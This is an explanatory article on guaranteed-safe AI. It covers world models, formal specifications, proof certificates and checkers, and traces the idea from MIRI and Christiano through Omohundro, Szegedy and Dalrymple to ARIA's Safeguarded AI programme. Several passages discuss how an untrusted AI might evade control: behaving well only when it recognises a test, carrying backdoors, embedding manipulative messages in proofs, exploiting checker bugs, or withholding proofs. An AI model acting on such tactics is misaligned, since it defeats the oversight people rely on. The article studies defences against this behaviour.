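# Relying on advanced AI to write its own world models and safety proofs

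## What guaranteed-safe AI asks AI systems to write

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches that give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defined the family. The guarantee depends on three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A *specification* states in a formal language which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* establishes how far the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

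People could not write all of this by hand for many of the systems that worry the authors, so the plan is to have capable AI systems write much of it, including systems that nobody yet has good reason to trust. A small, simple program would check the proofs, and people would have to judge the rest.

### Formal proofs and what they can be about

A *formal proof* is a finite list of statements. Each is an *axiom* (a starting point that needs no proof), an assumption, or a consequence of earlier lines by a fixed rule. When the proof rests on axioms alone, its last line is a *theorem*. For example, two axioms about whole numbers are that adding 0 to a number leaves it unchanged, and that adding the successor of *b* to *a* gives the successor of *a* + *b*. The number 1 is defined as the successor of 0, and 2 as the successor of 1. 1 + 1 is the successor of 1 + 0 by the second axiom, and 1 + 0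 is 1 by the first. So 1 + 1 is the successor of 1, which is 2. Each step only rearranges symbols according to a rule, and a program can check it without understanding what numbers are.

A *proof assistant*, such as Lean or Rocq, is software for writing and checking such proofs. When the argument above is written in Lean's language, Lean passes the finished proof to its kernel, the small part of the program that accepts or rejects it. Hartnett's *The Proof in the Code* describes how mathematicians use these checkers to break a problem into small pieces, solve them one at a time and put them back together, confident that every piece is correct. Finding a proof can take years, and there is no general method for doing it, but checking a finished proof is routine.

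*Formal verification* applies the same technique to programs and machines. Suppose a program takes two numbers and returns the larger. A specification could require that the result be at least as large as each input and equal to one of them. If the inputs are 64-bit numbers, there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible pairs, far too many to test. A proof covers them all by checking the program's two branches. If the first number is at least as large as the second, the program returns the first, which satisfies both requirements. Otherwise it returns the second, which also satisfies them.

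A system that acts on its surroundings needs a world model as well. For example, a controller might read a room's temperature once a minute and turn the heater on below 21 °C and off at 21 °C or above. In the world model, the temperature rises by at most one degree a minute with the heater on and does not rise with it off. The specification is that no reading exceeds 22 °C. The proof starts from a reading of at most 22 °C. If it is below 21 °C, the heater runs and the next reading is below 22 °C. If it is 21 °C or more, the heater is off and the next reading is no higher. So if the first reading is at most 22 °C, all later ones are too.

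This world model gives limits rather than exact predictions. It is a *conservative over-approximation*, meaning that it allows every behaviour the real room can show, and perhaps more, so a property that holds throughout the model also holds for the room. If somebody lit a stove, the model would no longer cover everything the room can do, and the room would overheat even though the proof about the model was still valid.

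### The definition

Dalrymple and colleagues require the specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, which they would ideally leave to collective deliberation. The verifier has to provide a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The world model has to cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and conservatively over-approximate them where feasible.

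An appendix to the paper puts this in mathematical terms:

- A policy *π* takes everything the system has observed and done so far and returns a probability distribution over its next action.
- A world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation.
- A specification *ψ* assigns to each policy and world model a value *ψ*(*π*, *m*) between 0 and 1.
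- A verifier computes or estimates that value. The system qualifies as guaranteed-safe if the verifier's answer lies in a permissible set.

In the heating example, *π* is the on-off rule, and *ψ* could be the probability that some reading exceeds 22 °C. The proof shows that this probability is 0 in the model. For a power grid, the permissible set might run from 0 to one in a million.

The world model returns a set of distributions rather than a single one because it has to represent both Bayesian uncertainty, where the modeller can put odds on what will happen, and Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can. People are the obvious source of Knightian uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They suggest that the world model list a class of things a person might do, and that the verifier check the specification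 against every one.

The guarantee can be a proof that failure is impossible, an upper bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges on such a bound with more computing time. The most important form for AI-written safety arguments is the *proof certificate*, a formal proof or other evidence that a machine can check step by step, so no one has to trust whoever produced it.

### Why the authors think testing falls short

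Developers mostly judge their most capable models by testing them and by paying people to attack them, which is known as red-teaming. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that this finds real faults, but argue that a clean result provides little evidence about faults the testers missed. ChatGPT went through several months of detailed evaluation, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its public release. In the extreme case, somebody may have planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

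Tests can be used to estimate failure rates. In the authors' example, if a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. (At 95% confidence, the usual statistical upper bound is about three per million miles.) But the estimate holds only while conditions stay as they were in the test. Human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which would make the earlier test results a poor guide.

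More capable systems make this worse in two ways, as Nora Ammann, one of the paper's authors, explains in *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The system may hide its failures from testers, for instance by behaving well only when it recognises a test. A powerful system may also change the world so much once it is in use that the test cases no longer resemble the situations it meets.

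The proposal's model for improvement is civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a little generous to the proposal, since engineers understand the physics of bridges well, and no comparably reliable theory exists for an AI system that deals with millions of people.

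A guarantee from a world model also depends on assumptions, as in the stove example. A test examines a few cases in the real world, while a proof covers every case in a model of it, and it is not obvious in general which is better evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that any strategy for safe AI has to rely on some beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least lets a regulator see and challenge them. They want testing to continue alongside the proofs.

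### Who writes and who checks

The hope of proving an AI safe is older than this framework. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used "Friendly AI" to mean AI with benevolent motivations that stay stable while it improves itself. They thought it was impossible to guarantee final outcomes, but that it might be possible to guarantee what the system is trying to do. For example, inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue could not establish that it would beat Kasparov, but might reveal that it searches for winning positions. The ideal was for people who deeply understood the AI's design to prove things about it before switching the AI on. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) also treats the proofs as being about the AI's internal structure, although it quotes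 Yudkowsky's hope that the AI would produce proofs of its own later rewrites. In guaranteed-safe AI, by contrast, the proof is about effects in a model of the world, the AI may remain a black box, and another AI may write the proof.

As Ammann explains on the podcast, the framework therefore uses AI in two ways. One AI system proposes an action or a plan, and the framework allows any method of building that system. Other AI tools help people write the world model and the specification. In the host's example, a neural network that nobody can interpret proposes that a self-driving car accelerate and turn the wheel. The verifier uses a model based on Newtonian physics to predict the result. If the result might break a rule about collisions or sudden changes of speed, the car slows down or pulls over. Ammann adds a further layer, which compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands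 control to a more cautious backup system when the two diverge.

How much an AI has to write depends heavily on the task, as two worked examples from Dalrymple and colleagues show. An AI that translates C programs into Rust needs a world model that describes little more than the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. An AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA needs one that describes how molecular structures relate to disease, which biologists only partly understand.

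Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues think this may not be enough for a system that deals directly with human users or the world economy. They suggest that language models write the world model as a probabilistic program, which contains random choices and so describes a range of possible outcomes. Experts could then read and audit it. An AI system could also propose specifications, criticise them, or construct cases on which two candidate specifications conflict. They expect AI to save the most specialised labour on the proof, where they also worry least about who did the work. They argue that checking a proof takes a few hundred lines of human-written code, so people need to understand that code but don't have to read the system or its proof.

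Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme on these lines. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, describes formal languages in which teams of people, and later AI systems, are to write world models, specifications and proof certificates. The programme first planned to pay for specialised AI to do this work. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that it dropped this plan because general-purpose models from the leading companies would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The change matters for trust because a general-purpose model is much less confined than the prover Dalrymple and colleagues described in 2024, which would know mathematics and computer science and almost nothing else, and could act only on a library of formal facts.

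| What has to exist | Who may write it | Who or what checks it | Mechanical check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | People, or AI systems that write it as a program or learn it from data | Experts, who audit it against observations and established science | No |
| Specification | People, or AI systems that work from people's descriptions | People who know what they want from it, perhaps with counterexamples from an AI | No |
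| Proof | People or AI systems | The kernel of a proof assistant, or another small checker | Yes, every step |

Software can assist with the upper two rows. It can compare a model's predictions with data, and a proof can show that one model is a sound simplification of a more basic one. In the most ambitious version, the chain of models runs down to the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even then, physics alone does not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells that somebody has to observe. And no program can certify that a formal sentence says what its writers meant. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the search for proofs, what people have to trust therefore becomes concentrated in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must audit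 carefully.

This plan raises three questions. The first is what a successful check establishes if the checker examines only the proof. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", which leaves open how good the assumptions are when an AI wrote them. The second is whether the plan is circular, because people must already trust an advanced AI to write the model and specification they will use to judge whether advanced AI is safe. Ammann's thesis assumes that AI can speed up the work without anyone trusting it blindly, but Ammann concedes that the benefit still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is. The third is whether the plan is feasible. According to the Singapore document, the models and methods available in mid-2025 could not support strong assurances about the most capable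 systems. A year later, Ammann reported that AI had progressed faster than the programme expected.

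## From proofs by researchers to proofs by AI

The Friendly AI programme already expected an AI to write some of the proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted researchers to prove properties of the first version of a self-improving AI. Before each rewrite of its code, the AI would have to prove that the new version kept the same goals. Later plans went further, allowing an untrusted AI to write the proofs.

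### What MIRI wanted proved

Yudkowsky wanted proofs because small risks add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite had an independent one-in-a-million chance of damaging the AI's goals, the chance that the goals survived a billion rewrites would be (1 − 10⁻⁶) to the power 10⁹, or about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero. In a 2005 comment that MIRI later quoted, Yudkowsky pointed out that proofs do not have this problem, because in a consistent axiomatic system a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. He compared proving a rewrite correct to verifying a computer processor. No known algorithm could prove a whole processor correct unaided, but a machine can verify such a proof if people choose the intermediate results. An AI at least as good at deduction as a human mathematician might be able to prove its own rewrites correct in a similar way.

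MIRI's staff did not think that a proof would make safety certain. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, explained why in MIRI's 2013 post by drawing a comparison with cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could efficiently break a certain encryption system could also factor very large numbers. But cryptographers only assume that factoring is hard. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could break the system far more easily by tricking its user into decrypting a text of the attacker's choice, which the formal security requirements had not covered. Some published proofs are also wrong. A four-page proof about a digital signature scheme, published in 2007, contained an undetected error, and other cryptographers broke the scheme two years later.

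Muehlhauser concluded that nobody could be completely certain that a formal definition of friendliness captured everything people care about, or that the reasoning contained no mistakes. The definition seemed the harder problem, because it requires a lot of philosophy, which people are bad at. MIRI's staff therefore tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly". They still thought proof was necessary: "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." But they did not insist on verifying the entire AI, and suggested that researchers might build only its top control layer in a way that allowed proofs.

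### Asking an untrusted AI for the proof

In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), Paul Christiano, later a prominent alignment researcher, considered what people could do if they learned to build a powerful AI before they learned to make one friendly. He suggested asking the unfriendly AI to design a friendly one. The scheme assumes that researchers have an automatic test that recognises at least some friendly programs. They run both the AI and the test under fully homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it, so the AI's output is unreadable. They then decrypt a single bit of the test's result, which shows whether the AI has produced a certifiably friendly design. If it has, they run the new AI and decrypt only its output.

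Yudkowsky doubted that people would have such a test when they needed it. The proofs MIRI had in mind began with a program built by well-meaning people and showed that each change preserved its goals. The programmers' good intentions were "still necessary, and assumed". A finished AI from a hostile author has no such history, so proving it friendly would require considerably stronger methods. Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely that people would have those methods and still be unable to build a friendly AI themselves.

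Christiano replied that Yudkowsky underestimated how much it would help to let a superintelligence write the proof. He argued that people would need a formal language that could express friendliness and in which a superhuman AI could find the proof, but would not need to know how to prove an AI friendly themselves. Guaranteed-safe AI relies on similar reasoning. Christiano conceded that defining friendliness formally might be as hard as the original problem, and regarded the friendliness test as the weak point of the scheme.

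Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010) took up another difficulty. A theorem can have many valid proofs, and a hostile AI could pick one that also contains a message designed to manipulate its readers. Christiano proposed a way of questioning the AI that was meant to remove this choice, but after other users objected, he added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

In *Design principles for safe AGI* (2011), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed a different way of getting proofs from AI. He planned a series of systems, each limited enough to be safe and each designing the next. People would build the first one for ordinary hardware and prove that it runs only on specified machines, uses only specified resources, shuts down in specified conditions and improves itself only in specified ways. That system would then design hardware that is easier to reason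 about, along with a less restricted successor with stronger guarantees.

In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013), Omohundro compared this to building a stone arch on a wooden form, which the builders remove once the arch is stable. The early systems would construct the safety proofs for later ones and help to model human values. In Christiano's scheme, the AI that supplies the design may be hostile, whereas Omohundro wanted every AI that took over from the first human team to have a safety proof of its own.

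Omohundro's list of properties also shifted the proof from the AI's goals to its behavior. A program can stay within its allotted memory and shut down on time whatever its goals. Proving that it will do so requires a formal model of the hardware, the operating system and the program's surroundings. Omohundro warned that "proofs are only as good as the accuracy of the model", and this applies even more strongly when the model has to cover a power grid or a city.

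In *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, proposed training AI on *autoformalization*, the translation of ordinary language into a formal language. Mathematicians had put only a tiny part of their subject into machine-checkable form, and formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture (about the densest way to pack spheres) had taken more than 20 person-years. An AI that could read ordinary mathematical papers would have far more material to learn from. Szegedy's 2019 draft extended the idea from mathematics to software. The system would turn a natural-language description into a formal specification, a program and a proof that the program was correct, and a small trusted kernel would check the proof.

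Szegedy's aim in the draft was strong general reasoning, not safety, but the draft already contained a warning about AI-written specifications. A system that learns from its own translations needs a filter strong enough to remove the bad ones. Otherwise, it trains on its mistakes and its translations get steadily worse. The kernel does not prevent this, since it can accept a proof of a mistranslated statement.

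### Dalrymple's open agency architecture

In December 2022, David Dalrymple's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* proposed combining AI-written proofs with AI-written models of the world. It was an early draft of what became the ARIA programme. It divided the work among many AI services. "Modellers" would write descriptions of how the world works, and "elicitors" would help people express what they want in the same formal language. People would review the results much as programmers review each other's code. Some services would look for problems, such as a sequence of events that met every request people had made but that they would still strongly disapprove of.

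Another AI would learn a policy, and a formally verified program would check the policy against the model and the safety requirements. AI could help this program search faster but could not affect the correctness of the check.

A commenter on the post illustrated the plan with the task of putting two strawberries, identical down to the level of cells, on a plate. People build a world model that runs from quantum chemistry up to strawberries and plates. Because they cannot get everything right, they use a set of models wide enough to contain something close to reality. The theorem to be proved is that, in every model in the set, the policy probably puts the strawberries on the plate and has no other large-scale effect. An untrusted AI then searches for a policy and a proof. If its policy would also do something harmful, the hope is that the harm occurs in at least one of the models, so that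 no proof exists. The commenter noted that finding such a policy might amount to building and aligning an advanced AI anyway, and that an AI capable of finding it would put the theorem under adversarial pressure.

The plan rested on several hypotheses. The first was that people could understand a world model detailed enough for the purpose. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), an explanation of the plan that uses Dalrymple's online name, ranks building this model among the most ambitious scientific projects in history. The second was that some set of features exists that people can understand and whose absence makes an existential catastrophe unlikely. The third was that the checking was feasible. Dalrymple found all of these plausible and expected that if any proved false, people would notice before using the system.

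In *A list of core AI safety problems* (August 2023), Dalrymple explained more clearly that people would check the concepts in the world model and the specification, rather than the AI's plan, which may be too complicated for anyone to follow. Scientific principles and requirements are generally much simpler than engineering blueprints. A superintelligent AI may help find the proof, provided that people have formally verified the checker. Dalrymple argued that this does not start an endless chain of checkers, because people can verify the last one by hand in a proof assistant. *Provably safe systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Omohundro, made a related case for relying on proofs from untrusted AI.

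### ARIA's first thesis

Dalrymple joined ARIA as a programme director and published the case for a programme in November 2023. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* stated the belief that people would eventually be able to build auditable models of the physical and social conditions that human flourishing depends on. The programme's first thesis, *Safeguarded AI: constructing guaranteed safety*, came out in February 2024. ARIA's budget for the programme was £59 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *Provably Safe AI (davidad agenda)*.

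In the thesis Dalrymple wrote the desired guarantee as a bound that holds across an infinite family *I* of plausible starting conditions:

for every *C* in *I*, P(the system's behaviour in *C* is unsafe) ≤ *p*.

The planned workflow for obtaining it had six steps:

1. Developers take a pretrained frontier model and make several copies, each fine-tuned for a different job.
2. One copy discusses risks and benefits with groups of people and proposes changes to the specification. Other copies propose changes to the world model, drawing on conversations with scientists, published papers or data.
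3. People audit every proposed change in a shared version-control system, which records the history of the model and specification.
4. Developers use reinforcement learning to turn another copy into the system that will do the work, training it to be easy to verify.
5. A further copy searches for a proof that this system meets the bound and writes a proof certificate.
6. A formally verified checker examines the certificate. If it accepts, the developers may put the system to use.

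The thesis limited the copies that write the model and specification to "roughly human-level" ability, while the one that searches for proofs could be far more capable. This is because people have to understand and correct the world model, which the proof assumes is right about what might happen, but they do not have to follow the proof itself.

One sample specification requires a less than one in ten thousand chance that, with the AI in control, someone comes to harm who would not have if the AI had done nothing. The world model therefore has to describe what happens both with and without the AI's actions, and it needs a formal definition of harm.

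ARIA divided the programme into three areas. The first would build the modelling language and the software for auditing and checking. The second would adapt frontier AI to write models and proofs and train verifiable controllers. The third would apply these tools to real problems, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain. ARIA aimed to show, in at least one narrow domain, a system that was more effective and more robust than existing practice and would be worth billions of pounds if fully deployed.

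In a later revision of the thesis, Dalrymple acknowledged that it was uncertain whether AI could find the required proofs. The programme would therefore also explore guarantees that converge only as computing time increases. For these, the certificate would record the run of a randomised algorithm that estimates the risk. People can check the record to confirm that the algorithm ran correctly, but not that its estimate is already accurate. ARIA broadened the programme in this way before it dropped the plan for specialised AI in 2025.

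### Documented influence and resemblance

These plans have similar parts, but only some of them have a documented connection to ARIA's programme.

| Plan | What the proof is about | Who writes the proof | Who or what checks it | Documented link to ARIA's programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | The AI keeps its goals when it rewrites itself | Researchers, then the AI | A machine | Dalrymple discusses and postpones Yudkowsky's goal for AI values |
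| Christiano | A finished AI is friendly | A possibly hostile AI | An automatic test | Dalrymple links to the post for its encryption scheme |
| Omohundro | The program stays within set limits | People, then each system for its successor | A formal proof system | Omohundro co-wrote the 2024 framework paper |
| Szegedy | A theorem holds, or a program meets its specification | An AI trained on mathematics | A small kernel | Szegedy co-wrote the 2024 framework paper |
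| Open agency architecture | A policy's effects are acceptable in the world model | An algorithm aided by capable AI | A formally verified program | Dalrymple's own earlier draft |

The link from the open agency architecture is the clearest, because in March 2024 Dalrymple added a note to the post saying that the ARIA thesis had largely replaced it. The evidence for Szegedy and Omohundro is less specific. Dalrymple and colleagues list Szegedy's 2020 paper and Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper as central examples of guaranteed-safe AI. This shows that they saw both papers as part of one family, but not that Dalrymple got the plan from either paper.

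The similarity between Dalrymple's ideas and Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky may be a coincidence. Dalrymple's 2023 list mentions cryptographic boxing only as an extra precaution that civilization could take if it became practical. Dalrymple's thesis credits the idea of checking an untrusted author's work to a 2011 computer science survey of certifying algorithms. These algorithms produce an answer along with enough information for a much simpler program to confirm that the answer is right.

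### From the AI's goals to its effects

If MIRI's proofs had worked, they would have applied to the AI wherever it went. An AI that wants people to do well has a reason to avoid dangers its designers never thought of. A proof about effects covers only the harms in the specification, the situations in the world model, and a limited task and period, and people have to start again for the next application.

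Yudkowsky had proposed that an AI should pursue people's *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Dalrymple deliberately chose a narrower aim for the open agency architecture. It would rule out some of the worst outcomes and secure a minimum of good ones, such as resources that let everyone keep at least their previous standard of living. This would give people time to work on the harder problem of values. With this narrower aim, they would not need to settle what friendliness is or understand how the AI thinks.

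An AI whose goals nobody has checked may have bad ones, so Dalrymple's 2023 list includes several containment measures. People would run the AI on formally verified software and control physical access to the machines. They would also limit the complexity of the plans they accept from it, so that the plans have too little room to hide a copy of the AI or a message. They would rely on a timer to shut down the deployed system, rather than on the AI's willingness to accept correction.

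It is also unclear whether people can postpone the question of values. A commenter on the list asked how a specification could rule out AI propaganda that makes people effectively insane. The commenter thought that people would first have to specify human values or solve deep problems about philosophical reasoning before they could tell harmful persuasion from a good argument. Dalrymple replied that the superintelligent AI would be allowed to argue only that its plan meets the specification. People would settle questions of value earlier, while drafting the specification, with help from AI no smarter than they are. The world model would also leave human behaviour largely open, and the scoring would penalise plans that pushed events away from the course they would have taken without the AI. Dalrymple conceded that somebody could misuse the system by adding a detailed model of how people respond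 to language. Even without deliberate misuse, the commenter did not see how a formal penalty could forbid propaganda while allowing the countless small changes to the future that almost any action by a powerful AI will cause.

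## Why a proof can be trusted when its author is not

RSA-896 is a 270-digit product of two large primes, published as a challenge to find them. In September 2026 Stephen Weis, who works at the AI company Anthropic, found them with the company's model Claude. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work of one graphics processor running for 30 years. Weis (2026) printed both factors in *RSA-896*, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them. Each factor has 135 digits, so long multiplication by hand takes about 18,000 single-digit products, and a computer finishes in far less than a second. A pocket calculator can check the last three digits. The factors end in 919 and 489, 919 × 489 = 449,391, and RSA-896 ends in 391.

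Anyone who multiplies the factors in full can confirm that their product is RSA-896, whether or not Weis and Claude are trustworthy. The multiplication does not show that the factors are prime or how Weis found them. Those claims need separate evidence.

### A check that leaves out the author

A proof checker works in the same way. It is a program *V* that takes a statement *S* and a certificate *c* and either accepts or rejects. *V* is *sound* if it meets this condition:

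for every *S* and every *c*, if *V*(*S*, *c*) = accept, then *S* follows from the axioms.

In the example, *S* is the claim that RSA-896 is the product of two smaller whole numbers, *c* is the pair of factors, and *V* multiplies them and compares the result with RSA-896.

The condition covers every possible certificate *c*, whether it was written by a careful mathematician, a hostile AI system or someone typing at random. A more capable author can write certificates that nobody else could find, but the condition covers those too.

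Soundness only covers the case where *V* accepts. If *V* rejects, *S* may still be true, because the author may have failed to find a proof or may be withholding one. An untrusted AI can therefore obstruct people by proving nothing, or by proving only what suits it. People also have to choose *S* themselves, because an AI that makes the choice can give them a valid proof of something useless.

A hostile author also makes errors in *V* more dangerous, because it will search for obscure bugs that an honest author would be unlikely to hit by chance. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* treats such a bug as a possible security hole in the whole system, and concludes that the checker must be small, simple and readable. The program that finds proofs does not have to meet these requirements.

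### The de Bruijn criterion

The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn began thinking about a formal checker for mathematics around 1967 and later designed a family of languages called Automath. *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath* (2022) explains that an Automath text is a "book" in which each new line must be correct given the lines before it. De Bruijn imagined that every mathematician would have a desk machine to verify their work. *Proofs, proofs, proofs, and proofs* (2010) quotes him admitting that he had expected such machines within five years of 1968. Automath eventually checked a whole textbook, Edmund Landau's construction of the real numbers.

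Barendregt and Wiedijk, in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, gave the name *de Bruijn criterion* to the requirement that a small program can independently check a proof assistant's proofs. A proof may fill several megabytes, but the checker only has to confirm that each step follows one of a small number of logical rules. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, points out that someone who completely distrusts a proof can write their own checker. They then have to trust only that program and the logic.

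In 1972, the computer scientist Robin Milner had trouble storing complete proofs because his proof assistant at Stanford ran on a computer that could address little more than 1 MB of memory. He designed its successor, Edinburgh LCF, to carry out each step of a proof but keep only the resulting theorem. Theorems had a protected data type, and only the code for the axioms and rules of inference could create them. Bugs elsewhere in the program could stop it from finding a proof but could not produce a false theorem.

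This design leaves no certificate for anyone else to check, so Paulson classes it as an alternative to the de Bruijn criterion. An untrusted AI's report that its own copy of such a program accepted a proof is weak evidence, so people would have to rerun the AI's proof script on a copy they control.

In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) recommended reading the checker instead of the proof. A machine can check whether a file contains a valid derivation, but a person has to decide whether the formal theorem means what its author claims. To do that, the person needs to read the theorem, its assumptions and the definitions it depends on, but not the intermediate results, which usually make up most of the file. Pollack also suggested running the check with different compilers, operating systems and processors, since the same error is very unlikely to occur on independent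 platforms.

Reading a checker's code instead of the proofs saves effort only if the code is shorter. Pollack repeats J Moore's remark that the code of the prover NQTHM was for a time longer than all the proofs it had checked. Reading the proofs would then have been less work for a sceptic. Modern checkers can be much smaller. The core of HOL Light is several hundred lines long, according to *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019), and a checker for the Metamath language takes about 300 lines of Python.

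### Programs that come with a proof

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) applied the idea to software from strangers. An operating system sometimes has to run a user's code with full access to memory, so a mistake could damage everything else on the machine. The paper's solution was *proof-carrying code*, machine code that comes with a formal proof that it is safe.

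The operating system publishes a safety policy. The author then sends the code and a proof. Before running the code, the operating system works backwards through the code's instructions and builds a statement that must be true if the code is safe. Each memory read adds the condition that the address is readable, and each write adds the condition that it is writable. Finally, a checker confirms that the proof establishes this statement.

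In one example, the operating system keeps a table whose entries each contain a tag and a data word. A user's program may read both words of its own entry but may change the data only if the tag is not zero. Necula and Lee wrote a seven-instruction program that adds 1 to the data when this is allowed. The proof had to show that both words are readable, and that the data word is writable whenever the tag is not zero. This follows from the policy, and the checker validated the proof in 1.4 milliseconds.

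The operating system derives the statement to be proved from the code it is about to run, so an author cannot attach a proof about a harmless program to a harmful one. If somebody alters the code in transit, the statement usually changes and the old proof no longer proves it. If somebody alters both the code and the proof and the check still succeeds, the new code also obeys the policy.

Necula and Lee tested the method on four packet filters, short programs that decide which network messages an application receives. Their theorem prover, which they called a toy, found each proof in about 5 to 10 seconds when it needed no human help. Checking a proof took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds, thousands of times faster than finding it. The checker was about five pages of C, simple enough that a programmer who distrusted it could write their own. Because the proofs made checks during execution unnecessary,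 the filters also ran about ten times faster than filters for the standard interpreter.

The policy covered memory access and required each filter to finish, but it didn't specify which messages a filter should accept, so a filter that rejected every message would have passed. The four filters also contained no loops. For a program with loops, the author has to supply *invariants*, conditions that stay true each time a loop repeats.

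### A certificate for a water tank

An invariant can also serve as a certificate for a physical system. The heating proof relied on one, a reading of at most 22 °C. Suppose a controller checks the level of a water tank at every step. If the level is at or below 7, the tank gains 1 unit; otherwise it gains nothing. Either way, it also loses between 0.2 and 0.6 units. The level starts at or below 7.8, and the specification is that it must never pass 9.

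An untrusted AI offers a certificate, the claim that the level never passes 7.8. Checking it takes two cases:

- If the level is at or below 7, the tank gains 1 and loses at least 0.2. The next level is at most 7 + 1 − 0.2 = 7.8.
- If the level is above 7 but no higher than 7.8, the tank gains nothing and loses at least 0.2. The next level is at most 7.8 − 0.2 = 7.6.

So whenever the level is at or below 7.8, it is still at or below 7.8 one step later. Since it starts in that range, it stays there forever and never reaches 9. The arithmetic is the same whether the AI found the number 7.8 by reasoning, by trial and error or by luck.

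A wrong certificate fails the check. If the AI had claimed that the level never passes 7.5, the first case would have exposed the error, because a tank at 7 that loses only 0.2 rises to 7.8. Any limit from 7.8 to 9 would work, so a person could easily have found one without the AI. An invariant is rarely that easy to find for a system with hundreds of interacting parts, where finding one takes most of the effort.

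Rain, like the stove in the heating example, could still break the proof's guarantee by overfilling a real tank. The proof also doesn't protect against harms that the specification omits, such as contaminated water.

### Continuous systems and neural controllers

The tank changes in steps, but many physical systems change continuously. Certificates for these systems are often functions of the system's state. For example, a weight on a spring with friction might have displacement *x* from its resting place and velocity *v*, with the velocity changing at the rate −*x* − *v*. The specification requires the weight to stay within 1 unit of its resting place.

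A suitable certificate is the function *E* = *x*² + *v*². Since *x* changes at the rate *v*, the rate of change of *E* is

2*xv* + 2*v*(−*x* − *v*) = −2*v*².

This is never positive, so *E* never rises. If *E* starts at 1 or less, it stays at 1 or less, and so does *x*². A person can check this without solving the equations of motion.

*E* − 1 is an example of a *barrier function*. Such a function is zero or negative in every starting state, positive in every unsafe state, and never rises as the system moves, so the system cannot get from a starting state to an unsafe one. A *Lyapunov function* is a similar tool for showing that a system stays near a resting point. It is zero at that point, positive elsewhere, and never rises as the system moves. If it decreases everywhere except at the resting point, then under mild conditions the system also settles there.

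For systems that involve chance, a certificate can establish an upper limit on the probability of failure. Suppose that a function *M* is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not increase on average from one step to the next. Then the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting value of *M*. If *M* starts at 0.000001, the risk is at most one in a million. Such a function, called a supermartingale, provides the kind of quantitative guarantee that guaranteed-safe AI requires.

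Ammann hopes to use certificates of this kind for systems that neural networks control. Proving directly that a network keeps a power grid stable may not be feasible. Developers could instead train another network as the certificate. AI would do the computationally demanding search, and a small trusted checker would test the result.

Ammann expects checking to take far less computation than searching, but it may still take a lot, and it is much harder than multiplying two factors to check their product. The conditions have to hold in every state, not only in those used in training. If a system has 20 variables and the checker divides each one's range into ten intervals, it has 10²⁰ combinations to examine. Better methods can rule out large regions at once, but the computation needed can still grow steeply with the number of variables and the size of the networks.

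### Tegmark and Omohundro's argument

*Provably safe systems* extends this reasoning to AI of any ability. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that no AI can prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible. Since proofs are easy to check, people can require one for each program or action, and build hardware that will not proceed without it. An AI may write the program and the proof, but not the checker. People would keep control of the specification, with help from AI.

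This argument holds only if the axioms are consistent, because contradictory axioms allow a proof of anything. The checker also has to be correct, and the checkers of real proof assistants have had bugs. As with the tank, the assumptions about the physical world have to be true, and the specification has to rule out the harms people care about. Finally, the proof has to apply to the system people actually run, which Necula and Lee ensured by deriving the statement to be proved from the code itself.

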